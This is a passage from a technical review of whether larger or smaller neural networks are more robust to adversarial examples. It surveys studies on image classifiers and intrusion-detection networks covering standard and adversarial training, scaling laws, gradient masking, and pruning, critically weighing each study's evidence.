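The experiment doesn't establish that explanation, though it is plausible. The Carlini–Wagner attack measured perturbations in l2, while FGSM limits them in l-infinity, and a network can become more robust in one norm and less robust in the other. The Carlini–Wagner attack also minimises the perturbation instead of keeping it within a fixed limit, so we can't tell from its success rate alone how large the perturbations had to be.

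Small gradients do not always mean masking. In the same paper, Sun and colleagues kept the type of network the same and enlarged the training set, partly with computer-generated images. The gradients shrank here too, but with enough data the networks became more resistant to every attack tested, including Carlini–Wagner, which Sun and colleagues regard as genuine robustness.

### Checking that the attacks worked

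Chen and colleagues asked whether failed attacks could explain the contradictory findings about size. They trained a convolutional network and a fully connected network on MNIST, and a residual network on CIFAR-10, each at ten widths, and attacked them with PGD at a range of budgets. The widths ranged from too narrow to fit the training data to heavily overparameterised.

Chen and colleagues' PGD attack used 100 steps of size 0.001, which cover a distance of at most 0.1, so it could fall short when the budget is larger. But they repeated the tests with AutoAttack, which chooses its own step sizes and includes an attack that needs no gradients. They also ran Indicators of Attack Failure, which checks for six known problems in gradient-based attacks, and found none.

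The larger networks made fewer errors under both PGD and AutoAttack. This is better evidence than a comparison using PGD alone, and it counts against the idea that gradient masking explains their whole advantage.

Some of the larger networks' advantage may still come from higher accuracy on unaltered images, since the error rates include images misclassified before any attack, and larger networks made fewer of those errors. But Chen and colleagues observe that much smaller networks could be almost as accurate on unaltered images but clearly less robust. A more serious limitation is the small scale of the experiments, in which the MNIST networks were trained on only 3,000 images and the CIFAR-10 networks on 20,000. Each test used 1,000 images, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

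Two studies with different measures suggest that larger networks are more robust. Khachaturov and Mullins found that robustness rose with size within model families, even after they divided it by clean accuracy. Their AutoAttack scores are lenient, though, because they counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. Von Berg and colleagues estimated average margins, which do not depend on a fixed perturbation budget, and found that these also grew with width.

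### A replication with small networks

Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, set out to replicate the finding of Mądry and colleagues that larger networks are more robust. He trained 26 small convolutional networks, with roughly 10,000 to a million parameters, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. He trained each network five times on unaltered images, tested it with FGSM and 20-step PGD, and averaged the results.

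Robustness scores increased with the number of parameters on all three datasets, but the improvement levelled off, and some larger networks were less robust than smaller ones. The networks also differed in filter size, pooling and the spacing of their filters, which may explain some of the exceptions.

Borji's main plots show the average of clean and robust accuracy rather than robust accuracy alone, and this average can rise even if robustness does not. For example, if a wider network raises clean accuracy from 60% to 80% while robust accuracy stays at 20%, the average rises from 40% to 50%.

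To address this, Borji divided each network's score by its clean accuracy, which would lower the score in the example from 0.67 to 0.63. In his data, the advantage of larger networks weakened but did not disappear, so better clean accuracy seems to explain only part of it.

The attacks were fairly weak. Each PGD step was 2/255, so 20 steps can move a pixel at most 40/255, or about 0.16, from where the attack starts, roughly half the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues allowed on MNIST. Borji did not use AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, so his experiments support the earlier finding but cannot rule out gradient masking.

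### Attacks that use no gradients

*From Attack to Defense* (Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024) used only black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see the network's parameters or gradients. SimBA tries small changes and keeps those that lower the score of the correct class. The Boundary attack starts from an image that the network misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it on the wrong side of the decision boundary. HopSkipJump also follows the boundary, using only the predicted labels.

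Within the ResNet, VGG and DenseNet families, changing a deeper ImageNet network's prediction took more noise. In one example, the HopSkipJump attack needed 8.4% noise to make ResNet-18 misclassify a picture of an airship, 16.3% for ResNet-50 and 28.6% for ResNet-152. A fourth attack, based on a genetic algorithm, also succeeded less often against deeper networks. The networks trained on CIFAR-100 did not follow this trend.

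Across network families, the number of parameters predicted robustness poorly. The table shows the average noise each attack needed to succeed on ImageNet, so a higher number means a more robust network. The noise is 1 minus the structural similarity index, a measure of how alike two images are.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | SimBA | HopSkipJump | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 143.7 | 0.035 | 0.024 | 0.027 |
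| ResNet-152 | 60.2 | 0.039 | 0.055 | 0.062 |
| Inception V3 | 27.2 | 0.038 | 0.058 | 0.071 |
| Xception | 22.9 | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.088 |
| GoogLeNet | 6.6 | 0.045 | 0.081 | 0.088 |
| MobileNet V2 | 3.5 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.031 |
| ShuffleNet V2 | 2.3 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.017 |

Juraev and colleagues conclude that medium-sized networks are the most robust on ImageNet. That conclusion depends on a few architectures and on how the size classes are defined. For example, they count DenseNet-169 as a heavyweight, although it has 14 million parameters, fewer than Inception V3 or Xception. On the CIFAR datasets the order changed, and fooling the lightest networks took the most noise under HopSkipJump and the Boundary attack.

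The ranking also depends on the attack and the measure. Under HopSkipJump and the Boundary attack, fooling GoogLeNet took more than three times as much noise as fooling VGG-19, but under SimBA it took only about 1.3 times as much. In Su and colleagues' tests, the VGG networks were among the six models with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, but GoogLeNet (listed as Inception-v1) was not.

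Gradient masking cannot affect these black-box attacks, but they can fail for other reasons. Juraev and colleagues stopped HopSkipJump after 20 iterations and the Boundary attack after 1,000. If the search is slower on a deep network, more noise will remain when the attack stops, even if the boundary is just as close.

### A scaling law for 36 models

The largest networks in this literature appear in a study by Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 image models, from classifiers with about 20 million parameters to systems with more than a billion, and fitted a line to the results:

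attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the network gets wrong after an attack alters them. The formula gives a rate of 42% for ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million parameters, and 20% for DINOv2-G, which has 1.14 billion. Each doubling in size lowers the predicted rate by about four percentage points. This trend can't continue past about 35 billion parameters, where the predicted rate reaches zero.

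The plotted rate is an average over six kinds of change: random shifts in colour, contrast and brightness; two kinds of geometric mask laid over the picture; manipulations with added objects; common image corruptions; and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. These changes can be large and plainly visible, and none is computed for a particular network, as a worst-case gradient attack would be. The formula therefore describes how well large models classify altered images in general. It does not show that they have larger margins, since a network can tolerate random changes without having a large margin. Zimmerli and colleagues call for tests with gradient-based attacks to see whether the trend holds.

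Even for these changes, size is only part of the explanation. DINOv2-G had a measured success rate of 10.3%, about half of what the formula predicts. Swinv2-L-384, with 198 million parameters, had a rate of 16.8%, compared with a predicted 30%. That 13-point difference is as large as the predicted effect of making a model ten times bigger.

Larger models also tend to be trained on more data, so Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a second formula that includes both quantities. A tenfold increase in parameters lowers the success rate by 12.5 points in this formula, while a tenfold increase in data lowers it by only 0.5, compared with 3.2 when data is the only variable. This suggests that size matters more than the amount of data, but the 36 models also differ in architecture, data quality and training method, which the formulas do not account for.

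### Shallow networks for intrusion detection

The strongest recent claim for smaller networks comes from outside image classification. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of networks that detect attacks in computer traffic. Attack success generally rose as the number of hidden layers increased from one to five. At a budget of 0.5, a network with one hidden layer, ReLU units and 30 input features kept the success rate below 30%, while deeper ReLU networks with adversarial training and all 123 features exceeded 50%. Part of that gap may come from the number of features, since extra inputs give an attacker more to change. All of the attacks (FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method) used gradients, so gradient masking could make a network look more robust than it is. elShehaby and Matrawy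 attribute the advantage of ReLU over other units to such masking. Masking by ReLU can't fully explain the effect of depth, because networks with tanh and ELU units also became more vulnerable as they got deeper. But the result may not apply to images, since an earlier study by the same researchers, *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025), found that depth reduced robustness on network traffic but made little difference on MNIST under FGSM.

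## Image classifiers trained on adversarial examples

Adversarial training is harder than standard training because the network has to fit an attacked version of every image. A small network may not have enough capacity for this. Larger networks have a clearer advantage after adversarial training than after standard training, but it is often modest and depends on the training settings, the amount of data and where in the network the extra parameters are.

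### Networks too small to train

Mądry and colleagues trained their series of MNIST networks, each twice as wide as the last, on unaltered images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples. Each doubling roughly quadruples the number of weights. The smallest network has about 12,500 weights feeding its 64 hidden units, and four doublings raise that number to 3.2 million.

PGD training failed on the smallest networks, which learned to give every image the same label. Standard training could produce accurate classifiers of the same size, so these networks had enough capacity to classify the original digits but apparently not the adversarially perturbed ones.

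A constant answer can be the best one available to a small network. A network that ignores the image and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and no attack can raise it. If a small network cannot get its average loss under attack below 2.3 any other way, ignoring the image solves the min-max problem. However, the experiment does not prove that no better solution existed, so training may simply have got stuck at the constant answer.

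Larger networks avoided the collapse, and their loss on PGD examples kept falling as their size increased. The jump in robust accuracy at about 200,000 parameters, which Bubeck and Sellke compared with their law, corresponds to two doublings. On CIFAR-10, a residual network with layers ten times wider also fitted the PGD examples better than the original network.

Extra capacity helped little when the training attack was weak. With the large perturbation limit of 0.3 used for MNIST, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations FGSM produces. They did badly on unaltered images and were not robust to PGD.

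Mądry and colleagues also found that as network capacity grew, transfer attacks became less effective and the gradients of the source and target networks became less alike. Testing with transfer attacks can therefore overstate how much more robust a large network is than a small one.

These experiments are good evidence that adversarial training requires a network of some minimum size. They are weaker evidence about networks well above that minimum, especially on CIFAR-10, where Mądry and colleagues compared only two widths.

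### Accuracy and stability

*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-developed argument that width has a drawback. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly and the label stays the same under adversarial perturbation. A wider network could label more images correctly but have less stable predictions, so its robust accuracy could rise or fall.

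They write the training objective as a sum of two terms:

minimise over θ the average of [ loss(x) + λ · (largest loss(x + δ) − loss(x)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalizes instability with weight λ. When λ = 1, the two copies of loss(x) cancel, leaving Mądry and colleagues' objective. Most of the experiments use TRADES, a popular variant in which the penalty measures how much the attack changes the network's output probabilities.

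Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer WideResNets, which are residual networks with extra filters, three times each on CIFAR-10 and tested them with 20 steps of PGD at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. A network of width 10 has ten times as many filters per layer as one of width 1, and roughly a hundred times as many parameters. The table gives the TRADES results in per cent, first with λ = 6, which the original TRADES paper recommends, and then with the best λ for each width. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is the share of correctly classified images that withstand the attack.

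| Width | λ | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy | Robust ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 | 62.7 |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 | 64.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 | 63.8 |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78 | 71.92 | 48.01 | 65.1 |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59 | 72.00 | 55.61 | 68.2 |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21 | 72.04 | 56.43 | 68.6 |

With λ fixed at 6, stability fell by about two percentage points when width increased from 1 to 10, as the argument predicts. Robust accuracy still rose by more than six points, because the wider network labelled many more images correctly. Width 5 did slightly better than width 10, but the gap of 0.27 points is smaller than the variation between training runs at width 10.

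The narrow network's higher stability comes entirely from images it misclassifies. At λ = 6, its stability exceeds its robust accuracy by 21.5 points, so it gives 21.5% of the test images a wrong but stable label. The network of width 10 does this for 13.1%. Among the images each network labels correctly, the wider network is slightly more stable.

The measurement may also favour the narrow network. Standard PGD raises the loss for the correct label, which may do little to move a misclassified image to a different wrong label. Measured stability would then be too high for misclassified images, and the narrow network has more of them.

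The results from ordinary adversarial training support Wu and colleagues' claim better. With λ = 1, the share of correctly labelled images that withstood the attack fell from 62.1% at width 1 to 59.3% at width 5 and 58.5% at width 10. Robust accuracy at the same widths was 48.0%, 50.9% and 50.1%. Some of the decline could come from harder images that only the wider networks label correctly, but robust accuracy was no higher at width 10 than at width 5.

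### Tuning the penalty for each width

Wider networks needed a heavier stability penalty. When Wu and colleagues chose the penalty weight λ separately for each width, the best value under TRADES rose with width from 9 to 12 to 18, and robust accuracy rose from 48.0% to 55.6% to 56.4%. All three networks then had a stability of about 72%, so the wider ones kept their advantage in clean accuracy without being less stable. Under ordinary adversarial training, the best robust accuracy was 49.2% for width 1 and 55.8% for width 10. The width-10 result came at λ = 2, the largest value tested, so a heavier penalty might have raised it further.

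Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, so researchers often tune λ on a small network and reuse it on a large one. Comparing the two networks with the same λ underestimates the large network's robustness.

Wu and colleagues also propose a way to choose λ that takes less compute. They tune it on a narrow network and record the final ratio between the ordinary loss and the instability penalty. When they train a wide network, they adjust λ continually to keep that ratio. For width 10, this gave λ = 16.4 and a robust accuracy of 56.5%, about the same as tuning by hand, and took 50 GPU-hours instead of 192.

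The slight lead of width 5 over width 10 at λ = 6 also depended on the attack. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test with three other attacks, width 10 did better under Carlini–Wagner (54.0% against 53.1%), FAB (52.7% against 52.1%) and Square Attack (57.6% against 56.8%). The same reversal occurred on CIFAR-100. FAB found more successful perturbations than PGD, so the PGD result is less reliable.

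The wider network was also more robust under AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues doubled the width of a 28-layer network, training with extra unlabelled images and the automatic λ, and robust accuracy rose from 60.0% to 61.8%.

### Does width make the loss steeper?

Wu and colleagues explain the lower stability of wide networks with a theorem about the gradient. They consider a fully connected ReLU network with H layers of m units, and assume that training moves the weights only slightly from their random starting values. With high probability, at every point within an l2 budget ε of a given input,

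‖gradient of the loss with respect to the input‖₂ ≤ C·√(mH)

where C is a constant. Quadrupling the width therefore doubles the limit. The proof has four steps.

1. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the network's output multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to that output. A constant bounds this slope.
2. At a given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off. The gradient of the output is then a product of the weight matrices, with the rows for inactive units set to zero.
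3. With the initial random weights, the length of this product is at most of order √(mH).
4. Training changes the weights, and perturbing the input can switch some units on or off. Together, these changes alter the product by at most about (R/√m + ε)^(1/3) · H² · √(m log m), where R limits how far the weights move. If R/√m + ε is small enough, this is no larger than the term in step 3.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the slope itself grows as the square root of the width, and that this explains why wider networks are more vulnerable. The theorem does not show this, because the slope could stay constant or fall even as its upper bound increases with width.

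The theorem also covers only tiny perturbations. It requires R/√m + ε to be at most c/(H⁶(log m)³), where c is a small constant and H is the number of layers. For a network with 34 layers, H⁶ alone is about 1.5 billion.

Their measurements are better evidence. They trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and recorded the largest l1 norm of the loss gradient over the ten steps of each attack. This norm determines how fast an l-infinity perturbation can raise the loss. It was generally larger for wider networks, so their loss did become steeper near the training images.

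The loss can get steeper without the margins shrinking, because the score gap may grow faster than the slope. In these experiments, the network of width 10 had much higher robust accuracy than the network of width 1.

### Where the parameters are

A smaller network can be more robust if parameters are removed from the right place. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) started with WideResNet-34-10, which has 34 layers, a width factor of 10 and about 46 million parameters. Most of the network consists of three stages, each with five blocks of layers. They varied the depth of each stage separately, so that each stage could have 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks, and trained all 125 resulting networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial examples.

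Some networks with about 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with more than 80 million. Among networks with about 20 million, robust accuracy under PGD varied by about six percentage points, depending on how the blocks were divided among the stages. The five most robust networks each had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The most robust network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last. It had half the parameters of the standard design, which ranked 45th.

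However, the best network is small only in parameter count. In a WideResNet, each stage has twice as many filters as the one before and works on an image with half the height and width. A block in the last stage therefore has about 16 times as many weights as one in the first, but does about the same amount of computation. The best network has 17 blocks instead of the standard 15, so it does slightly more computation, even though it has half as many weights.

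Removing blocks from either of the first two stages made the network less robust, which counts against the idea that fewer parameters help in general. There was also a limit to how much of the last stage Huang and colleagues could remove, since taking it out completely lowered robust accuracy by two points.

Reducing the last stage's width worked about as well as reducing its depth. Huang and colleagues cut that width from 10 to 4, leaving 17 million parameters, then scaled the whole network up and down while keeping its new shape. The accuracies in the table are percentages, and the attack is 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

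| Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 80.61 | 50.90 | 63.1 |
| 4.27 | 84.31 | 54.07 | 64.1 |
| 17.05 | 87.00 | 54.99 | 63.2 |
| 38.33 | 87.68 | 55.33 | 63.1 |
| 68.12 | 88.12 | 55.35 | 62.8 |

Once the shape was fixed, larger networks were again more robust, but the gains shrank rapidly. Going from 1 million to 4 million parameters added 3.2 points, while going from 17 million to 68 million added only 0.4. The network with 4.27 million parameters was more robust than the standard design, which has more than ten times as many.

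At every size, about 63% of the correctly labelled images withstood the attack (last column), so almost all of the gain in robust accuracy came with the gain in clean accuracy. Unlike the Inception networks in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment, these networks did not keep a larger share of their accuracy as they grew.

Huang and colleagues tested the new shape with AutoAttack and found a small gain in robust accuracy. They compared a standard WideResNet with 66 million parameters to a reshaped one with 68 million, using the best version from each training run. Reshaping raised robust accuracy from 49.2% to 50.0% with ordinary adversarial training and from 51.8% to 53.5% with TRADES. Reshaping VGG-11, an older convolutional network, cut its parameters from 9.2 million to 5.8 million and raised its robust accuracy from 39.8% to 40.7%.

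*RobArch* (2023) describes a similar pattern in networks with four stages. Networks were more robust when depth increased over the first three stages and fell sharply in the fourth. But combining the best individual settings did not always improve the network, so a rule found by varying one feature at a time may fail when several change together.

### The Lipschitz explanation

Huang and colleagues attribute the benefit of a smaller last stage to a lower Lipschitz constant. They prove that, for a fully connected network with independent Gaussian weights, the expected Lipschitz constant is at most the product over all layers of

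(√(units in the previous layer) + √(units in this layer)) · σ

where σ is the standard deviation of that layer's weights. They take this as a sign that wider and deeper networks are less robust.

The effect of width disappears if the weights shrink as layers get wider, as they do under common initialisation methods. With h units in every layer and He initialisation, σ is √(2/h). Each factor is then 2√h · √(2/h) = 2√2, or about 2.8, whatever the width. The bound still grows with depth. For 34 such layers it is about 2 × 10¹⁵, too loose to be informative about a real network.

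To test the idea in trained networks, they used PGD to find the largest change in a network's output relative to the size of the perturbation, and averaged this slope over the test images. Shrinking the last stage lowered the average slope and made predictions more stable. Narrowing the second stage also lowered the slope of the whole network, but neither stability nor robust accuracy improved, so a lower average slope was not enough to make a network more robust.

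The smallest network in the scaling experiment, with 1.07 million parameters, had a much lower slope and better stability than the larger ones. But it had the lowest robust accuracy because it misclassified more images.

### A recommendation for smaller models

In *The investigation of robustness differences for variously-sized models in adversarial attacks and defense*, Shen (2024) applied ordinary adversarial training to VGG16, ResNet18, GoogLeNet and vision transformers, then attacked them with FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The larger models were notably less robust than the smaller ones, and Shen recommends smaller models for practical use.

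This comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because the four designs differ in many other ways. Vision transformers, for example, split an image into patches and relate them to one another, while the other three use convolutions. The size ranking is also ambiguous, since GoogLeNet has more layers than ResNet18 but fewer parameters.

Shen suggests that the larger models did worse because they extract features differently and train less efficiently. If so, the difference is at least partly due to architecture and training rather than size. A larger model that needs more data or a longer schedule will look fragile if it gets the same training as a smaller one. The result is a reasonable warning for anyone with a limited training budget, but it does not show that shrinking a given design makes it more robust.

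### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks can become less robust if training continues for too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter called this robust overfitting. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the number of passes through the CIFAR-10 training set from 200 to 400 lowered robust accuracy from 50.8% to 50.2%. The usual remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that was most robust on separate validation images.

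Wu and colleagues traced the decline to a loss of stability. As training went on, accuracy on clean images did not fall, but attacks changed more of the predictions.

Gowal and colleagues report that Rice and colleagues found higher robust accuracy in wider networks despite robust overfitting, although a network with less capacity might be expected to overfit less. In Huang and colleagues' AutoAttack results, robust overfitting had little connection with size. Between each network's best point and the end of ordinary adversarial training, VGG-11 (9 million parameters) lost 2.6 points of robust accuracy, DenseNet-121 (7 million) lost 3.2, and a WideResNet (66 million) lost 3.1.

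The problem nearly disappeared when Huang and colleagues trained the same WideResNet with 500,000 extra images, and the network lost less than 0.1 points. They also used a different training method for that run, so the extra data may not account for all of the improvement.

### Varying depth and width

In one of the most careful comparisons of size, Gowal and colleagues trained WideResNets with four depths and three widths on CIFAR-10, with and without 500,000 extra images from a large web collection. An ordinary classifier labelled the extra images. They measured robust accuracy against a combination of two attacks from AutoAttack and a third, called MultiTargeted. Each cell of the table gives robust accuracy in per cent, first without the extra images and then with them.

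| Layers | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.8 / 58.4 | 51.8 / 59.8 | 51.8 / 59.9 |
| 34 | 51.2 / 58.5 | 51.1 / 59.6 | 52.9 / 60.9 |
| 40 | 51.9 / 59.5 | 52.2 / 60.4 | 53.2 / 61.0 |
| 46 | 52.0 / 59.4 | 52.7 / 60.6 | 53.2 / 61.1 |

The largest network has about seven times as many parameters as the smallest, and its robust accuracy is 2.4 points higher without the extra images and 2.7 points higher with them. Results for the smallest network varied by only about 0.25 points between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall trend. Some individual increases in size made no difference, such as increasing the width of the 28-layer network from 15 to 20.

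For similar training time, adding depth sometimes improved robustness more than adding width. A network with 46 layers and a width of 15 took about as long to train as one with 28 layers and a width of 20, and was 0.7 to 1 point more robust.

Other training choices mattered more than size. The extra images raised robustness by seven to nine points at every size, so the smallest network trained with them was about five points more robust than the largest network trained without them. Removing weight decay from the smallest network lowered its robustness by five points, about twice the gain from a sevenfold increase in parameters.

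Gowal and colleagues also show that a weak attack can make a large adversarially trained network look more robust than it is. They trained a WideResNet with 267 million parameters using MART, a variant of adversarial training. Its accuracy was 71.1% under 20-step PGD but only 60.6% under their stronger attacks. This gap is far larger than most of the differences in accuracy between network sizes.

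In Gowal and colleagues' experiment, robust accuracy was still rising with size when the networks already had far more parameters than CIFAR-10 has training images. They cite similar results on ImageNet from Xie and Yuille, who extended a residual network to 638 layers. The smallest network in the CIFAR-10 experiment has 36 million parameters, so the experiment can't show what happens in small networks.

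### Compute and data

Larger networks need more computation, which researchers could instead use for longer training or stronger training attacks. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) varied network size, training length and attack strength across 320 models trained on CIFAR-10. They fitted a curve to the most robust model at each level of compute and found that AutoAttack accuracy was proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.01.

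Ten times as much compute multiplies robust accuracy by only 10^0.01, or about 1.023, which would raise it from 60% to 61.4%. A hundred times as much would raise it to 62.8%.

The formula doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because compute also increases with the number of training passes and attack steps. Debenedetti and colleagues examined the design choices separately and found that size mattered more when the training set included a million synthetic images. Without those images, the choice of training loss and the use of weight averaging, which smooths the parameters over the course of training, had a large effect.

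Debenedetti and colleagues' results also show how sensitive these comparisons are to details. They tried to reproduce a published model with an AutoAttack accuracy of 63.6%, using the same architecture and settings, and got 59.9%. That 3.7-point gap is larger than the difference between the smallest and largest networks in Gowal and colleagues' table. Debenedetti and colleagues trained only one model for most settings and give no confidence intervals, so small differences in their results could also be due to chance.

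### The best size for a fixed budget

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated the effects of size and data. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. The loss here combines errors on clean and attacked images. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

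Under this formula, adding parameters always lowers the loss if the amount of data stays the same. That is partly an assumption, because the formula has no term that would let a larger network do worse. But the formula accurately predicted results for two datasets that Bartoldson and colleagues left out when fitting it, so any harm from size in this range was probably small.

When compute is limited, making a network larger can make it less robust. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training images, so a network with twice as many parameters can be trained on only about half as many images with the same compute. If the network is too large, the harm from having too little data outweighs the benefit of the extra parameters.

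With high-quality synthetic images, the best network size N and dataset size D grow at about the same rate as compute increases. In one version of the fit, the best N is proportional to compute^0.48 and the best D to compute^0.52, so a hundred times as much compute should go towards a network about 9 times as large and a dataset about 11 times as large. With the lowest-quality images, a different fitting method gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, so more of the compute should go into the network.

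Bartoldson and colleagues used these results to improve on the previous leading WideResNet, which had 267 million parameters and an AutoAttack accuracy of 70.7%. With the same compute, they trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.6%. This is good evidence for choosing a smaller network when compute is fixed, but the advantage comes from the extra training data that the smaller size allows, not from a simpler decision boundary.

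According to the formula, a network half the best size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss, because additional images can make up for the missing parameters. Someone who plans to use a network many times might accept the extra training, since a smaller network takes less compute to run.

With a larger compute budget, the best network was also larger. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 94-layer WideResNet of width 16, with roughly 365 million parameters, on 500 million images. It reached 73.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the highest at the time.

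### A ceiling that size cannot remove

Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect synthetic data. The researchers suspected that some attacked images no longer show the object in their label. To check, three of them and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had misclassified.

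They judged 727 of these images invalid. In some, the original object was no longer recognisable. In others, the attack had produced a clear picture of something else, which fooled most of the people as well as the network. Excluding all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

People would correctly classify an estimated 90.5% or so of the full attacked test set, close to the predicted ceiling. The estimate is rough because it comes from three people who knew the research and assumes they would have labelled the other 7,371 images perfectly. Its agreement with the formula could be partly a coincidence. But if an image no longer matches its label, no network of any size should be expected to give that label.

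## Shrinking a trained network: pruning, quantisation and distillation

Training a small network from random weights means finding a good function and representing it with the same few parameters. Compression mainly involves representing the function, because most of the search took place while the larger network was being trained. Compression can therefore help to distinguish two reasons why small networks might be fragile. If training them fails to find a robust function, compressing a robust large network should produce a robust small one. If they can't represent such a function, compression should fail too.

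### Three ways to shrink a network

Pruning ranks a network's weights, filters or layers by importance, deletes the lowest-ranked ones, and adjusts the rest through further training, called fine-tuning. Magnitude pruning, which uses the simplest ranking rule, deletes the weights closest to zero.

Pruning can move the decision boundary towards the data or away from it. For example, the boundary x₁ + 100x₂ = 0 has a margin of 0.01 at the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Deleting the weight of 100 leaves the boundary x₁ = 0, with a margin of 1. But magnitude pruning would delete the weight of 1, leaving the boundary x₂ = 0, which passes through both points.

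Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 8 instead of 32. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, 8 bits allow values about 0.008 apart, so rounding changes a weight by at most 0.004. In a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs of size 1, these errors mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 0.2, which hardly matters if the score is 100. With 2 bits, the typical shift would be about 19. Some methods also round the signals passed between layers, which can cause gradient masking because a rounded signal has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

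Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one, the teacher. The student learns to match the teacher only on the inputs used in training. If those inputs are all unaltered images, the student can copy every label and still have much smaller margins than the teacher. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness also applies to students.

### Pruning after standard training

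Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, cite Occam's razor as a reason to expect a link between robustness and sparsity, the share of weights that are zero. They repeatedly deleted the smallest weights and retrained two small networks on MNIST and two deeper ones on CIFAR-10. They measured accuracy under FGSM and a randomised version of it, and the average l2 perturbation that DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to change a prediction.

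Moderate pruning made the networks more robust, but heavy pruning made them less robust, sometimes before clean accuracy fell. Guo and colleagues also tested two extremely sparse MNIST networks from an earlier pruning study. A fully connected network with 98.2% of its weights pruned was more accurate under FGSM than the original (38.2% against 26.6%), but DeepFool could fool it with a smaller perturbation (1.11 against 1.39). A convolutional network with 99.1% of its weights pruned did worse than its original on both tests.

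Their theoretical explanation is weaker than these measurements. They prove that randomly deleting more weights lowers an upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant near an input. The reduction comes from the chance that pruning switches off every unit in the last hidden layer, which would make the network's output constant. In their fully connected network, each of the 100 units in that layer has 300 inputs. If all those inputs are active and 90% of the weights are deleted at random, the probability that a given unit loses every connection is 0.9^300, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The theorem therefore provides almost no information about the effect of moderate pruning.

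*Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression* (Balda, Behboodi and colleagues, 2019) offers another reason why sparsity might help. If most weights are close to zero, a much simpler network gives nearly the same outputs. There are fewer simple networks, so one is less likely to resist attacks on the training data by luck and then fail on new data. This limits the gap between training and test performance under attack. The guarantee doesn't ensure robustness on the training data, and it covers the simplified network rather than the original.

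### How strong is Jordao and Pedrini's result?

Jordao and Pedrini pruned three networks on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned them on unaltered images only. The table gives the change in accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 8/255, in percentage points.

| Network | Filters removed | Layers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | +3.68 | +3.20 | +0.36 |
| MobileNetV2 | +0.64 | +1.44 | +1.05 |
| VGG16 | −2.21 | not tested | not tested |

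Removing filters from ResNet56 with a different scoring rule gave the largest gain, 4.29 points. Clean accuracy rose slightly in most cases, including VGG16.

The researchers used only one gradient attack, FGSM. Their other tests covered the centre of the image with a blank square or applied changes such as blur and contrast, none of which involves searching for the nearest point on the decision boundary. On ImageNet, they tested a pruned ResNet50 only on common image corruptions. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) calls the FGSM evaluation potentially unreliable.

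The gains might well disappear under a stronger attack. Pruning raised ResNet56's accuracy under FGSM from 21.6% to 25.3%. *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that residual networks of five widths, also with standard training on CIFAR-10, all scored 0% against PGD, an iterated attack, at the same budget. A gain of a few points under FGSM is therefore poor evidence of larger margins.

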